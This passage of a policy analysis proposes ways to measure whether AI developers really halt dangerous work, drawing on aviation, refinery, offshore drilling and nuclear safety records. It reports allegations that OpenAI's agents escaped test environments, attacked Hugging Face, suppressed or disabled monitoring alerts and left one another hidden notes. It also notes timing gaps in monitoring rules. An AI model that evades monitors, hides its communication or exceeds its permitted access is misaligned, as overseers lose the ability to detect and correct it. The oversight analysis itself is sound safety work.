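An outsider should read an AI developer's conditions for a halt before reading the share of cases meeting them in which it halted. Even a careful developer would have a low rate if its conditions were very broad, and a developer could reach 100% with conditions so narrow that they covered almost nothing. In aviation, Blajev and Curtis recommend separating the definition of a stable approach from the criteria for deciding to go around. An AI developer could similarly publish one set of conditions under which staff must consider a halt, a stricter set under which they must halt, and a count for each.

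Accident files can make go-arounds look more common than they are. A Foundation task force analyzed 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and found that crews had begun a go-around in 17% of cases, several times the rate for unstable approaches in general. The two groups of flights are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that incidents reported in newspapers may be a poor basis for estimating an AI developer's use rate.

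Airlines also did not fix the problem despite having good figures. When Blajev and Curtis wrote, compliance had been poor for many years, and they describe managers as generally disengaged from the problem. Of the 880 people who visited the page for their survey of managers, 164 completed it, a response rate of 18.6%, compared with 34% for pilots, whose survey was much longer. Blajev and Curtis treat this as a first sign of disengagement, though it also means that the managers who did answer may not be typical. They recommend that airlines set compliance targets and follow up, without punishing anyone, on each approach that continues to an unstable landing. Airlines would then be investigating the cases in which nobody stopped, which a list of halts omits.

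### Stops that workers do not think of as stops

Halts can be as hard to count as halt occasions. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, describe three months that one of them spent observing a water utility. Most of their evidence comes from six crews, ten operators in all, who repaired leaks and burst pipes. They defined a stop-work decision broadly, as any case in which a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members.

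By that definition, crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days observed. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half of their jobs, usually by returning them to the office that scheduled the work. They did so because the job needed a bigger crew or different tools, would run past the end of the shift, or would cut off many customers' water at dinner time. Several of these decisions made the work safer, since a better-equipped or less tired crew took over, but the operators did not regard them as safety decisions.

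The scheduling office knew about these jobs because the crews had returned them. If a safety department had asked operators to report each time they stopped work for safety, it would probably have heard about very few stops. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a requirement on a safety checklist. An operator found that a job lay inside a rail corridor and asked for a rail observer, without having opened the checklist.

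The paperwork was a poor guide in other ways too. All but one crew said that at least one of that day's checklists contained items impossible to satisfy. Some crews ticked these items, some left them blank and some put a cross beside them, but they all then did the work in much the same way. An auditor who compared the forms would have found differences that did not exist in the crews' work.

A low count of formal halts may have an innocent explanation, since staff may postpone or rearrange risky work before anybody needs to invoke the right. For example, an AI researcher who delays an experiment until a better-isolated computer is free would be unlikely to report the delay as a halt.

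However, such adjustments are weak evidence that staff would stop something expensive. The water crews could hand over a job easily because another crew would finish it. They were more reluctant to do so when customers had no water, and they carried on if a job was urgent and no replacement crew was available. An engineer who stops a company's largest training run cannot hand it to another crew. The utility may also have been unusually good at listening to its workers. Operators there did not have to justify a decision to stop, and local supervisors arranged which teams the researcher visited.

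### Counting the requests as well as the stops

California's 2017 refinery rule distinguishes recommending a shutdown from ordering one. As the United Steelworkers explain, any employee, including a contractor's, may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down because of a process safety hazard. The operator may then shut the unit down, partly or completely, without management's permission. A refinery that logs both recommendations and shutdowns can report how often a shutdown followed a recommendation.

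Suppose that workers recommended a shutdown 20 times in a year and operators shut the unit down after 12 of those recommendations. The resulting figure of 60% is a useful measure of how the people in charge respond to a request, but it differs from the use rate. It may overstate the use rate because it leaves out times when workers noticed a hazard and kept quiet, or understate it because it includes mistaken recommendations.

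This suggests a way of breaking down the use rate for an AI developer. Leaving aside automatic stops and those that management orders on its own initiative, a halt requires somebody to notice the problem, then to invoke the right, and then to have management's compliance:

use rate = share noticed × share of those invoked × share of those upheld

If staff notice 90% of halt occasions and invoke the right on half of those, and managers uphold 90% of the invocations, the use rate is about 41%. A second developer would have the same use rate if its staff noticed only 45% of occasions but always invoked the right, and its managers also upheld 90% of invocations. The first developer needs to find out why its staff are afraid to speak up, while the second needs better monitoring. Neither the total number of halts nor the use rate would show which remedy to try. A record of requests would help,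 especially if someone later checked how many occasions staff had missed.

Some workplaces already keep records of this kind. In 2021, the union and the Delaware City refinery agreed on a process that lets employees stop a job they believe to be unsafe, without losing pay even if there was no hazard. If the supervisor cannot settle the matter, it goes to the department manager and the president of the local union. Each case must be entered in the refinery's electronic reporting system, and a joint committee reviews the entries periodically. The entries therefore reach people who do not report to the manager whose job was stopped, but the agreement does not make them public.

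### More than 80 incidents at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had independently found.

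These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the state has an interest in making the number sound alarming. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", which is not quite what he alleges in the complaint. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. In the remarks NPR quoted, he did not dispute the figure.

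If the figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI is roughly right, it bears on λ, the rate at which halt occasions arise. An outsider who had assumed one occasion every two years would have to explain why so many losses of control produced so few occasions. Suppose that only eight of them met the conditions for a halt. We would then expect six or seven halts if the use rate were 0.8, and about one if it were 0.1. The number of halts would therefore be very informative if OpenAI published it with the dates and details of the incidents.

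An outsider can't calculate a meaningful use rate from what is already public. Dividing the three main stops that OpenAI announced in August and September (see the previous section) by 80 gives just under 4%, which happens to be close to the pilots' rate. But each announced pause covered many jobs, and employees may have stopped any number of individual runs without an announcement. One pause may also have been a response to several incidents. Without a list, nobody outside can tell which of the 80 called for a halt.

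Many of the incidents may not have called for a halt. An agent that briefly contacts a website against instructions has slipped out of control in some sense, but a sensible rule might not require anyone to stop the run. In other cases the activity may have ended before anyone knew about it. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. By then staff could not have halted the attack, though they could still have halted similar tests. Several incidents may also have had one cause, such as a flaw in a shared test environment, and a single halt would have dealt with them all. Some early incidents may have happened before OpenAI had any written condition for halting that applied to them. Its 30-minute rule, for example, dates only from August.

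Halt occasions can also arise without any loss of control. Astra's possible Critical rating in August was one, although nobody had accused Astra of escaping. A test suggesting that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be another. To count halt occasions from a list of incidents, someone would therefore have to compare each case with the rules in force at the time, then add the occasions that involved no incident.

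The meaning of a halt count depends heavily on how the rules define an occasion to halt. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does not apply if the monitoring software misses a breach, so a developer with poor monitoring could have very few occasions to halt under such a rule and still halt on every one. California alleges that in the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The missed signs would count as occasions to halt if the definition were based on what the agents did, but not if it were based on alerts.

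AI also poses a problem that aviation does not, because the system being monitored may interfere with the record. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A count of halt occasions that relies only on a developer's internal alerts could therefore be too low even if everyone at the company is honest.

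OpenAI has begun to disclose some incidents voluntarily, and it told the Associated Press that it had created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. If OpenAI applied the framework consistently and published the results, outsiders could better estimate how often dangerous situations arise. They would still need to know which ones met a condition for a halt and how staff responded. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public material and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". If a state government cannot get the list with subpoenas, an ordinary outsider has little chance of getting it unless the law requires OpenAI to publish it.

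### What a useful register would contain

A public register would have an entry for each halt and for each request that management refused. The table lists eight fields for an entry. Its last column shows how much of each field could be filled in from the published accounts discussed in the previous sections for OpenAI's stop in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet.

| Field | What the entry would state | OpenAI's stop in September 2026 |
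|---|---|---|
| Role of the invoker | Researcher, safety officer, executive or automatic system | Not stated |
| Trigger | Which condition applied, and how staff learned of it | Monitoring software flagged that the model had got past its internet restrictions |
| Work stopped | One job, one kind of training, or all work on a model | The affected run, and then reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models |
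| Time to stop | Time from the first alert to the halt | About two and a half hours for the affected run |
| Duration | Time from the halt until work resumed | 11 days for the wider pause |
| Outcome | Real danger, false alarm or unresolved, and any repairs | A real breach; OpenAI fixed flaws before restarting |
| Who allowed resumption | The role of the person or group that approved the restart | Not stated |
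| Overruled requests | Requests that management refused or reversed, with its reasons | Not stated |

OpenAI's accounts are fairly informative about the technical side of the incident, but they leave gaps about who had the power to stop and restart the work. An outsider would need to know this to judge a halt right.

A halt means little if the manager who opposed it can lift it ten minutes later. United Steelworkers quote an agreement at Chevron Phillips Chemical under which work cannot resume until the affected staff have discussed the safety issues and reached a consensus. An AI developer might reasonably prefer a different rule, since a consensus among hundreds of researchers could take months. But the register should show whether the people who raised the concern had any say in the restart.

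A company will be least willing to publish the halt requests it overruled. One overruled request does not prove that a halt right is nominal, because the person who asked for the halt may have misread a log. Knowing how many requests were overruled, and why, would help a reader judge. A developer that reports upholding nine requests and refusing one has a better claim to a real halt right than a developer that reports two halts and omits its refusals.

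The register should include false alarms. If every halt turned out to be necessary, staff are probably waiting until they are certain, and some will wait too long. Havinga and colleagues cite an argument from research on resilient organisations that a company must support people who stop work for safety even when they turn out to be wrong. A register with several unnecessary halts, and no sign that anyone suffered for them, would be good evidence of that support.

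These eight fields would still describe only the occasions when someone acted. Calculating a use rate would also require register entries for occasions when nobody did. Some of these could come from alerts that met the written conditions but did not lead to a halt. Others would emerge only later, when the developer reviewed old records, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that reviewed the records of all its high-risk runs every few months, much as an airline reviews its flight data, could add the occasions it had originally missed.

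There is also a way to estimate how many occasions remain undiscovered. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population from two samples. Suppose that a developer's software finds 40 halt occasions, that a separate team of reviewers finds 20, and that ten appear on both lists. The software has found half of the reviewers' cases. If it is equally good at finding the rest, the 40 it found are about half of the total, which would be around 80. In general:

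estimated total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) ÷ number on both

Here the two lists together contain 50 different occasions, so about 30 would still be missing. The method assumes the two searches are independent. In practice, both would tend to find the obvious cases and miss those an agent had concealed, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate. The estimate would still give readers some idea of how incomplete the register was, which a simple list cannot do.

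Some entries in a register would describe security flaws that attackers could use, so a developer would have to withhold certain details until engineers had fixed the flaws. Naming a role instead of a person gives limited protection if only three people hold that role. Publishing entries in small batches after a delay would help with both problems, as long as the total for each period appeared on time.

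A long form might also discourage the small early stops that prevent a crisis. The water utility's operators stopped readily, in part because they did not have to explain themselves. A developer could avoid much of this problem by collecting the basic facts automatically. Software like the system that OpenAI uses to cut off its models could log the time of each halt, the job it affected and the account that ordered it, and leave the employee to add a sentence about the reason. The software could not log a request that a researcher made in a corridor and her manager refused on the spot, so one of them would have to enter it in the register.

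## How do organisations distort their counts of stopped work?

Once somebody rewards or punishes a company for the number of halts in its register, the company's staff and managers can respond by changing when they stop work or by changing what they write down. Changing the record is usually much easier. Stopping a training run may delay a team by three days, while logging a stop that would have happened anyway takes five minutes. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

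The pressure can push a count up or down. A developer that wants legislators to think it careful benefits from a high number of halts, and one that wants investors to think its models are under control benefits from a low number. The published figure is then:

reported halts = real halts + padding − halts left out

A report of ten halts could mean ten real ones, two real ones padded with eight trivial ones, or 25 real ones of which 15 went unrecorded. An outsider can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction. These cases also leave out the halts that people didn't call because they feared how the count would affect them.

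No AI developer is known to publish a regular count of halts. All claims in this section about how a developer might distort such a count are therefore inferences from other industries.

### A card a day on the Deepwater Horizon

Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, ran a safety programme called START. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), all Transocean staff on the rig had to submit a card every day describing a good or bad practice they had seen, and had 15 minutes in each shift to fill it out. Transocean treated the number of START observations as a leading indicator, a figure used to spot danger before an accident. But with a daily card required from everyone, a crew of 100 would submit 36,500 cards a year whether or not anything was wrong.

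In March 2010, Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, reviewed safety management and culture in Transocean's North American division. Transocean had commissioned the review after four fatal incidents. The reviewers presented their findings on the Deepwater Horizon five weeks before the well blew out. Crew members on the rig said that the "one a day" rule for observation cards led to unnecessary observations, which diluted the real concerns, and that safety meetings dealt with the number of cards rather than their content.

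Press reports in 2010 said that the review had found workers entering fake data. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board makes the milder charge that the extra cards were unnecessary. An auditor looking for false cards would miss unnecessary ones that are true. For example, a worker who needs a card for the day might truthfully write that a colleague had fastened his harness properly, and that card would still add one to the total.

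Some serious observations also went unreported under the same system. Some of the crew hesitated to write cards because they feared that a colleague would be disciplined, and one told investigators that he had seen people lose their jobs over a bad card. The crew were also more likely to report easily visible hazards, such as missing safety glasses, than a dangerous build-up of pressure in a well, which is harder to spot on a walk around the deck. The count could therefore be high while the crew reported little about the danger that eventually killed people.

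It is less clear how afraid the crew were. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) quotes the review's finding that 43.6% of survey participants feared reprisal if an incident or near miss occurred. Nearly 40% believed that Transocean used investigations to assign blame. But the survey covered several Transocean offices and vessels, so these figures do not describe the Deepwater Horizon alone. On that rig, the reviewers found a safety culture that was "robust, largely fair, and inclusive", and nearly everyone felt able to raise a concern. The crew thought they had influence over problems that the rig could fix by itself, but little over decisions made further up the company.

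An AI developer could easily have the same split. Its researchers might feel free to stop their own experiments but think it pointless to challenge the company's largest training run, which is another reason to report the two separately.

Transocean called its stop-work procedure a "Time Out for Safety". The crew filled in cards every day, but the U.S. Coast Guard found that none of them had called a time out before 20 April, despite faults in maintenance and training that investigators later documented. The Coast Guard attributed this partly to fear of reprisal and partly to Transocean's failure to give the rig's managers a way to assess the risks.

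gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* disputes this account. It complains that the Coast Guard judged Transocean's culture without mentioning START, the company's main safety programme, which it describes as "recognized by the entire industry". The objection is fair, but the industry's recognition shows that START had a good reputation, whereas the crew complained about what the programme had become on the rig.

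Suppose an AI developer told each research team to log one safety pause a month and published the total in its annual report. Most teams would probably find a pause to log. A team that had a serious reason to stop might log its pause too, but the total wouldn't distinguish it from the others.

### Forty halts, of which two cost anything

An organisation can pad its count of halts using only true entries. The table shows a hypothetical year in which an AI developer reports 40 halts. The last column gives the chip-hours lost, which is the number of AI chips a halt left idle multiplied by the hours they were idle.

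| What staff recorded as a halt | Entries | Chip-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a job that had already crashed or finished | 16 | 0 |
| Holding back a job that was waiting for free chips anyway | 13 | 0 |
| Stopping a job just before planned maintenance | 9 | 0 |
| Stopping a small experiment on 500 chips for six hours | 1 | 3,000 |
| Stopping a large run on 10,000 chips for three days | 1 | 720,000 |

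Across its 40 halts, the developer gave up an average of about 18,000 chip-hours per halt, but the median was zero, and one halt accounts for more than 99% of the total. A second developer that stopped a run of the same size four times, for two days each, would report only four halts but would have given up 1.92 million chip-hours, more than two and a half times the first developer's total.

A company with a nominal halt right could produce the first 38 entries as easily as a company with a real one, so they should hardly change an outsider's belief about whether the right would be used. The last entry is worth investigating, starting with who ordered the stop.

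### Calling a halt something else

Every count depends on how someone classifies each event. The U.S. Coast Guard describes a 2009 audit of another rig, the Transocean Driller, which found that earlier breaches of the safety management rules were still unresolved. The auditor was DNV, a company that checked Transocean's compliance on behalf of the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered its rigs. The Coast Guard thought the failure to fix known problems called for a "major non-conformity", but DNV recorded an ordinary one. Anyone who later counted only major non-conformities would have missed the case.

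Reporting rules can keep events out of a count without anyone making a questionable decision. In 2008, Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig had a flood and, in a separate incident, a total loss of power. Because the rig flew the Marshall Islands flag, Transocean did not have to report either event to the US Coast Guard. An American-flagged rig would have had to report both, but a foreign-flagged rig had to report only deaths, injuries to five or more people at once, and injuries that incapacitated someone for more than 72 hours. Transocean did report both events to the Marshall Islands, which investigated neither, since its policy was to investigate only incidents that met an international definition of a serious casualty.

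An AI developer could disguise a halt by recording it as maintenance, a software upgrade or a change of schedule, and it might want to do so shortly before selling shares. A developer that wanted credit for caution could instead describe a late delivery of chips as a safety pause. If the register covered only stops of 24 hours or more, managers could also restart a run after 23 hours to avoid having to explain the stop publicly.

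### Bonuses for a quiet year

Some employers in effect pay workers for not reporting injuries. A rate-based incentive programme rewards workers if few of them report an injury or illness, so a worker who doesn't report a sprained wrist protects his own bonus and his colleagues'. A behaviour-based programme instead rewards workers for doing something, such as recommending a safety improvement.

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined whether such rewards discourage injury reporting. The auditors found little research, but several experts told them that certain kinds of programme do affect reporting. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is too thin to support a confident estimate of how many injuries go unrecorded.

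The programmes were common. ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012) summarises GAO's estimates from a 2010 survey: 25% of US manufacturers had incentive programmes, 22% had rate-based ones and 14% had behaviour-based ones, so at least 11% had both types. Almost 70% used demerit systems, which discipline workers for unsafe behaviour, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says*. A demerit system can discourage reporting even without a bonus, because a worker who reports an injury may have to admit breaking a rule.

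Missing reports also mislead the regulator. GAO points out that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, uses employers' own injury records to decide where to direct its enforcement. An employer whose workers don't report injuries therefore looks safe and is less likely to get an inspection that might reveal the underreporting.

GAO judged that OSHA had taken only "limited action" and recommended guidance across all of the agency's cooperative programmes. OSHA pointed to a March 2012 memo warning its regional and whistleblower managers about policies that discriminate against workers who report injuries. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) quotes the approach OSHA considered better, which was to reward workers for taking part in safety work, such as identifying hazards or helping to investigate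 near misses. The rewards OSHA suggested were modest, such as T-shirts for members of safety committees.

This advice removes the reason to hide an injury, but it can recreate the problem on the Deepwater Horizon, where everyone had to identify something every day. The problem starts when a company sets a quota, whereas a small thank-you for a useful suggestion probably does little harm.

Executive bonuses can be just as badly designed. Transocean based the safety part of its senior managers' bonuses on injury rates, the potential severity of incidents and the number of dangerous objects dropped on its rigs. In the 2009 plan, safety made up 20% of the bonus and financial results 70%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that in 2010, the year of the blowout, the formula produced a safety payout of 115%. A board committee cut this to 67.4% because of the deaths, but Transocean still called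 2010 its "best year in safety". After a public outcry, the chief executive apologised and the executives' safety bonuses went to the families of the dead workers.

Transocean's figures may have been accurate, and nothing in this episode suggests that it hid injuries to reach 115%. The figures measured ordinary accidents that hurt one person at a time, and a rig can have few of those in the same year as a catastrophe. An AI developer's honest count of halts can also mislead as badly as a false one, for example if the company halts promptly whenever a model leaks customers' data but never halts over signs that a model is evading its monitoring.

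A count can also stay low because people have disabled whatever would have triggered an entry. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew routinely set gas alarms so that false alarms would not wake sleeping people. They also bypassed an automatic shutdown system because restarting it was a nuisance. A 2009 audit by BP, for whom the rig was drilling, found that no single person could say which alarms were overridden. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the crew's motive was convenience, so they may not have been trying to lower a count.

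AI developers will face the same temptation, since being woken by false alerts exhausts engineers. Suppose that 20 alerts a year meet the conditions for a halt and staff stop work on ten of them. If the developer then makes the monitoring software less sensitive and eight of the ignored alerts disappear, the use rate rises from 50% to 83%, even though staff behave exactly as before. Some of the lost alerts may have been false, which would make the change sensible, but the new rate cannot show whether they were.

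### Shutdowns that operators might put off

Nuclear power is the closest parallel to counting halts, because its regulator counts the stops themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores each reactor partly on its number of unplanned scrams, or rapid shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation, which is most of a year. A reactor with a rate above three gets closer oversight. The count includes both manual and automatic scrams.

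This design worried people in the industry. An operator who sees an ambiguous reading should shut the reactor down, but she might wait another minute to see whether the reading settles, because a shutdown would count against the plant. In response, the commission piloted a replacement for the indicator in 2000, but it eventually decided to keep manual scrams in the count.

There is a reasonable case for counting manual scrams. If they did not count, operators who saw an automatic scram coming could press the button first and keep it off the record. The shutdown might be safe, but the regulator would no longer see the fault that made it necessary. The allowance of three also helps, because a single cautious shutdown does not bring extra inspections. It helps much less at a plant that has already had three with months of the year left.

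The worry is hard to test. If the operator hesitates and the reading returns to normal, nobody records anything. If the automatic system shuts down the reactor first, the plant records the scram as automatic. A rising share of automatic scrams might suggest that operators are waiting too long, but it could also mean that the automatic system has improved.

Penalties for lost time create the same hesitation even when no one counts stops. A multinational audit of North Sea drilling in 2012 and 2013, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites, found that penalties for underperformance, such as too much downtime, were common. The auditors could not tell how companies managed the effect of those penalties on drillers' safety decisions.

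An AI company could discourage halts without having any safety statistic. If it judges its infrastructure team by the share of time that its chips are busy, every halt damages the team's results. A regulator that inspected developers more closely after a certain number of halts would add to the pressure, particularly as a developer neared that number. The halts most likely to disappear from the count are the doubtful ones, which staff call before they are sure. If automatic systems make nearly all of a developer's halts, the software may be excellent, or employees may be avoiding halts to protect their careers.

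### What the remedies catch and what they miss

Reformers could try at least five remedies, each of which leaves some distortion untouched.

| Remedy | Works best against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| No numerical targets | Padding to fill a quota | Relabelling to please investors or legislators |
| Sampled audits of individual cases | Padding | Halts and requests that nobody recorded |
| Comparison with computing-cluster logs | Relabelling | Halts that staff were afraid to call |
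| Reporting cost and duration | Padding | Suppression |
| Publishing overruled requests | Suppression by managers | Requests that staff never made |

The first remedy, which takes few resources, is to use a reported count to start an inquiry. Transocean's president, Steven Newman, suggested doing this in September 2009, when he wrote to senior managers that he was "not convinced at all" that the company had the right leading indicators. He proposed asking the managers in charge of each rig how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion. He expected them all to answer zero, and he wanted the next question to be how they knew. To find out, they would have to go and look. An AI developer's board could respond to a report of no halts in the same way.

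Even if a company abolishes its own targets, journalists and legislators can still compare totals, and executives who know this may prefer one label to another. Staff may also infer an unwritten target from which kinds of team get promoted.

Sampled audits deal well with padding. In the invented year above, an auditor who picked five of the 40 halts at random would have a 76% chance of drawing only costless ones, and any draw would include at least three. She would quickly realise that most of the total was costless halts. But she should also look at what each job was doing when it stopped and speak to the person who stopped it, rather than only read the entries. When Transocean audited the Deepwater Horizon in 2009, its auditors said little about the crew's risk plans for safety-critical tasks except that the plans should mention the company's management system more. The U.S. Chemical Safety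 Board later found several of the rig's plans vague and lacking in hazards specific to the well.

An auditor who samples only from the register will never find a halt that someone kept out of it, so she should also sample from the alerts. If staff wrongly ignored ten of 200 serious alerts, a random sample of 20 would have about a 66% chance of including at least one of them. That is a decent chance for a modest amount of work, but the sample can't reveal cases where the monitoring software raised no alert.

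Computer logs offer a partial check on what people report about stopped work. AI training runs on clusters, which are large groups of connected chips, and the software that allocates the chips normally logs when each job starts and stops and how many chips it uses. An auditor could check that each job reported as halted had been running beforehand and stopped at the stated time, which would expose the 16 dead jobs in the table. She could also look for large jobs that stopped without an entry in the register, which would turn up a safety halt that someone had filed as maintenance.

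An investigator could not tell from the logs alone why a job stopped. A hardware fault, a change of plan and a safety halt can all appear as a job that ended, so she would also need messages or witnesses. She would have to track individual jobs as well as the cluster's total use, because a company can give the idle chips to another project within minutes, which reduces the computing time lost to the halt. She also could not identify cases where an engineer wanted to stop a run but did not dare to, because the logs would show a job running normally.

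Reporting the duration of each halt and the chip-hours lost, two of the details a public register could contain, lets any reader spot padding without an audit. However, the chip-hours figure can mislead. Suppose an engineer stops a run on 10,000 chips at the first odd sign, finds the fault and restarts within an hour. Her halt loses 10,000 chip-hours, while a colleague who waits until the same fault needs three days of repairs loses 720,000. Readers who took lost chip-hours as a measure of courage would admire the colleague, although the engineer did better. Publishing the figure might also deter people who were already reluctant to stop. It is useful for finding the halts worth examining, but it should not become a new score.

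Publishing overruled requests is the best protection against managers who refuse to stop work and leave no record of it, but managers could still get around it. A manager could persuade a worried researcher to withdraw her request, or promise to "keep an eye on it" and record the matter as resolved. To prevent this, the company would have to log each request as soon as someone made it and publish the withdrawn ones too. Trivial requests can also hide the refusal of serious ones. If managers grant 38 trivial requests and refuse two serious ones, they can truthfully announce that they upheld 95%.

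Some of these remedies work better together. For example, cluster logs can confirm how long a halt lasted, and an auditor can ask why a researcher withdrew her request. A halt that nobody requested is the hardest case because it leaves no entry to audit and no interruption in the logs. Lloyd's Register learned about the unnecessary cards on the Deepwater Horizon by asking the people who had filled them in.

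## Can drills show that a halt would happen?

Halt drills can reveal when people fail to request a halt. The organisers create a situation in which someone should stop the work, so they can count the times when nobody does.

A technical drill tests whether a company can stop a run once somebody gives the order, how quickly it can do so, and how much work it loses. A decision drill tests whether a person facing an ambiguous warning and an expensive run would give the order at all, and whether colleagues and managers would obey. Passing technical drills, however often, therefore doesn't show that a company would halt a run in practice.

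The breakdown of the use rate in the section on published counts needs one more term to include the technical side:

chance of a halt = share noticed × share of those invoked × share of those upheld × share of those carried out

In that example, the first three shares multiply to about 41%. If the technical system works 99% of the time, the chance of a halt is about 40%. Making the system perfect would add less than half a percentage point. If staff invoked the right on three quarters of the occasions they noticed, instead of half, the chance would rise to about 60%. Technical drills are easier to run than decision drills, so a developer may be tempted to publish only the technical results and let readers assume the other steps would work too.

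### Oil-spill exercises without warning

For years, US agencies have tested oil companies with surprise drills, in which officials tell the operator of a terminal, ship or offshore platform to respond to an imaginary spill and then watch the response. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 019/26* (2026), a notice to its local units, says that a floating barrier should be in place within one hour and equipment for skimming oil off the water within two, though officials may allow some extra time. A company gets no credit for just bringing the equipment to the site. By the same standard, an AI researcher should get credit only for actually stopping a run, not for saying in a meeting that she would.

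Companies sometimes fail unannounced drills. According to Grist's *BP fined after it fails surprise spill containment inspection*, BP twice failed such exercises at its Curtis Bay terminal in Maryland because it could not contain a small spill in the time allowed. The government fined BP and demanded a review of its response plans and independent audits of 12 facilities. EHS Daily Advisor's *Unannounced FRP Drill Yields $177,500 Fine for Mass Co* describes a similar case in Massachusetts after an exercise in March 2012.

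The most detailed public account of what such exercises find is *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020), by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore oil. BSEE ran 28 of these exercises in 2018 and 2019. Eleven were full-scale exercises that involved deploying equipment, although bad weather postponed one deployment. Some response team members let the first call go to voicemail because they took the unfamiliar number for spam. In one exercise, officials simulated a power cut, and the operator found that it could not use its underwater robot to work the blowout preventer, the device that seals a well in an emergency.

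Both faults have equivalents in AI. The first would matter for any rule that depends on paging people. The second is a reason for a developer to test its halt system while something else is broken, because a test on a healthy system might miss a failure like that of OpenAI's automatic stop in September.

In the exercises, some companies also mistook the evaluators for participants, which caused delays, and BSEE sometimes saw "over-coaching" of people who should have known their jobs. BSEE decided to stop combining the roles of evaluator, participant and controller.

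Outsiders learn less from these exercises than they might hope. BSEE pooled the lessons from all 28, so readers cannot tell which companies did badly. According to *ACN 101/17* (2017), the U.S. Coast Guard reports to the Department of Homeland Security how many exercises it conducted and how many of them companies completed successfully. However, its annual notices to units list quotas without pass rates. In a Coast Guard account of an exercise on Guam, the facility met the aim "satisfactorily", which a developer could write about almost any drill.

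Few emergency response plans are tested. The Environmental Protection Agency counted 55 unannounced exercises, while about 3,800 facilities must have a response plan (EPA 2022). The Government Accountability Office found that the Coast Guard had verified salvage and firefighting arrangements for only 71 of more than 3,000 ships' plans. Testing would be easier in AI, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models and each could have a drill every month.

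The tests can also be predictable and mild. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 471/23* (2023) exempts a ship from further Coast Guard exercises for 36 months after it passes one. An AI developer can replace its managers and rewrite its safety framework in much less time. The 2017 notice limited exercises to an "average most probable" spill and told units not to run several at once to strain a clean-up contractor. An AI drill with one alert at a quiet time would also fail to test the response under strain, since a real escape might set off dozens of alerts.

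Operators of American nuclear plants must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing one, and to notify state and local authorities within another 15. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long tracked the share of such decisions and notifications that staff get right and on time, mostly in drills. A plant that falls below 90% over two years can expect closer oversight. This is a good model for measuring speed and accuracy, but the plants largely score themselves, and the indicator does not measure whether an operator would shut down a profitable reactor against a manager's wishes.

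Airlines and hospitals come closer to testing that kind of courage in their simulators. An instructor playing the captain or senior doctor makes a deliberate mistake, and observers record whether the junior colleague objects, how clearly, and how the colleague responds if ignored. An AI developer could use this design with few changes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's August 2026 rule is the easiest published commitment to test, because it has time limits. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces output and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. If the alert is of the highest class, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The monitoring is required for reinforcement learning and evaluations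 that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model. For Astra, it covers all use with tools.

An outside assessor could time each step separately.

| Step | Published limit | How a drill could test it |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the activity until monitoring surfaces it | None | Stage suspicious activity at a known time and record when, or whether, the software flags it |
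| From then until the alert | 30 minutes, as an aim | Compare the times of the flag and the alert |
| From the page until somebody responds | None | Page the teams at night or on a public holiday |
| From the page until staff clear the alert or decide to pause | 30 minutes | Give staff evidence that they cannot explain away in time |
| From the order to stop until the model's output ends | 35 seconds | Stop a real job and record its last output |

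A company that met every time limit would stop the work about an hour after its monitoring detected the problem, but nothing limits how long detection can take. Forlini reports that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had spent months leaving one another notes on a message board that staff did not know about. The time limit in OpenAI's rule would not have started until the monitoring software flagged something.

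The September breach was in effect an unplanned drill for the later steps. Almost all of the two and a half hours passed after someone started to review the alert, so a developer that tested only its alerts would have missed the slowest part.

Staff can also avoid a pause by declaring a false alarm. OpenAI requires them to establish "conclusively" that the alarm is false. Outside a drill, it may take weeks to find out whether they were right, but the designers of a drill already know whether the alarm is false.

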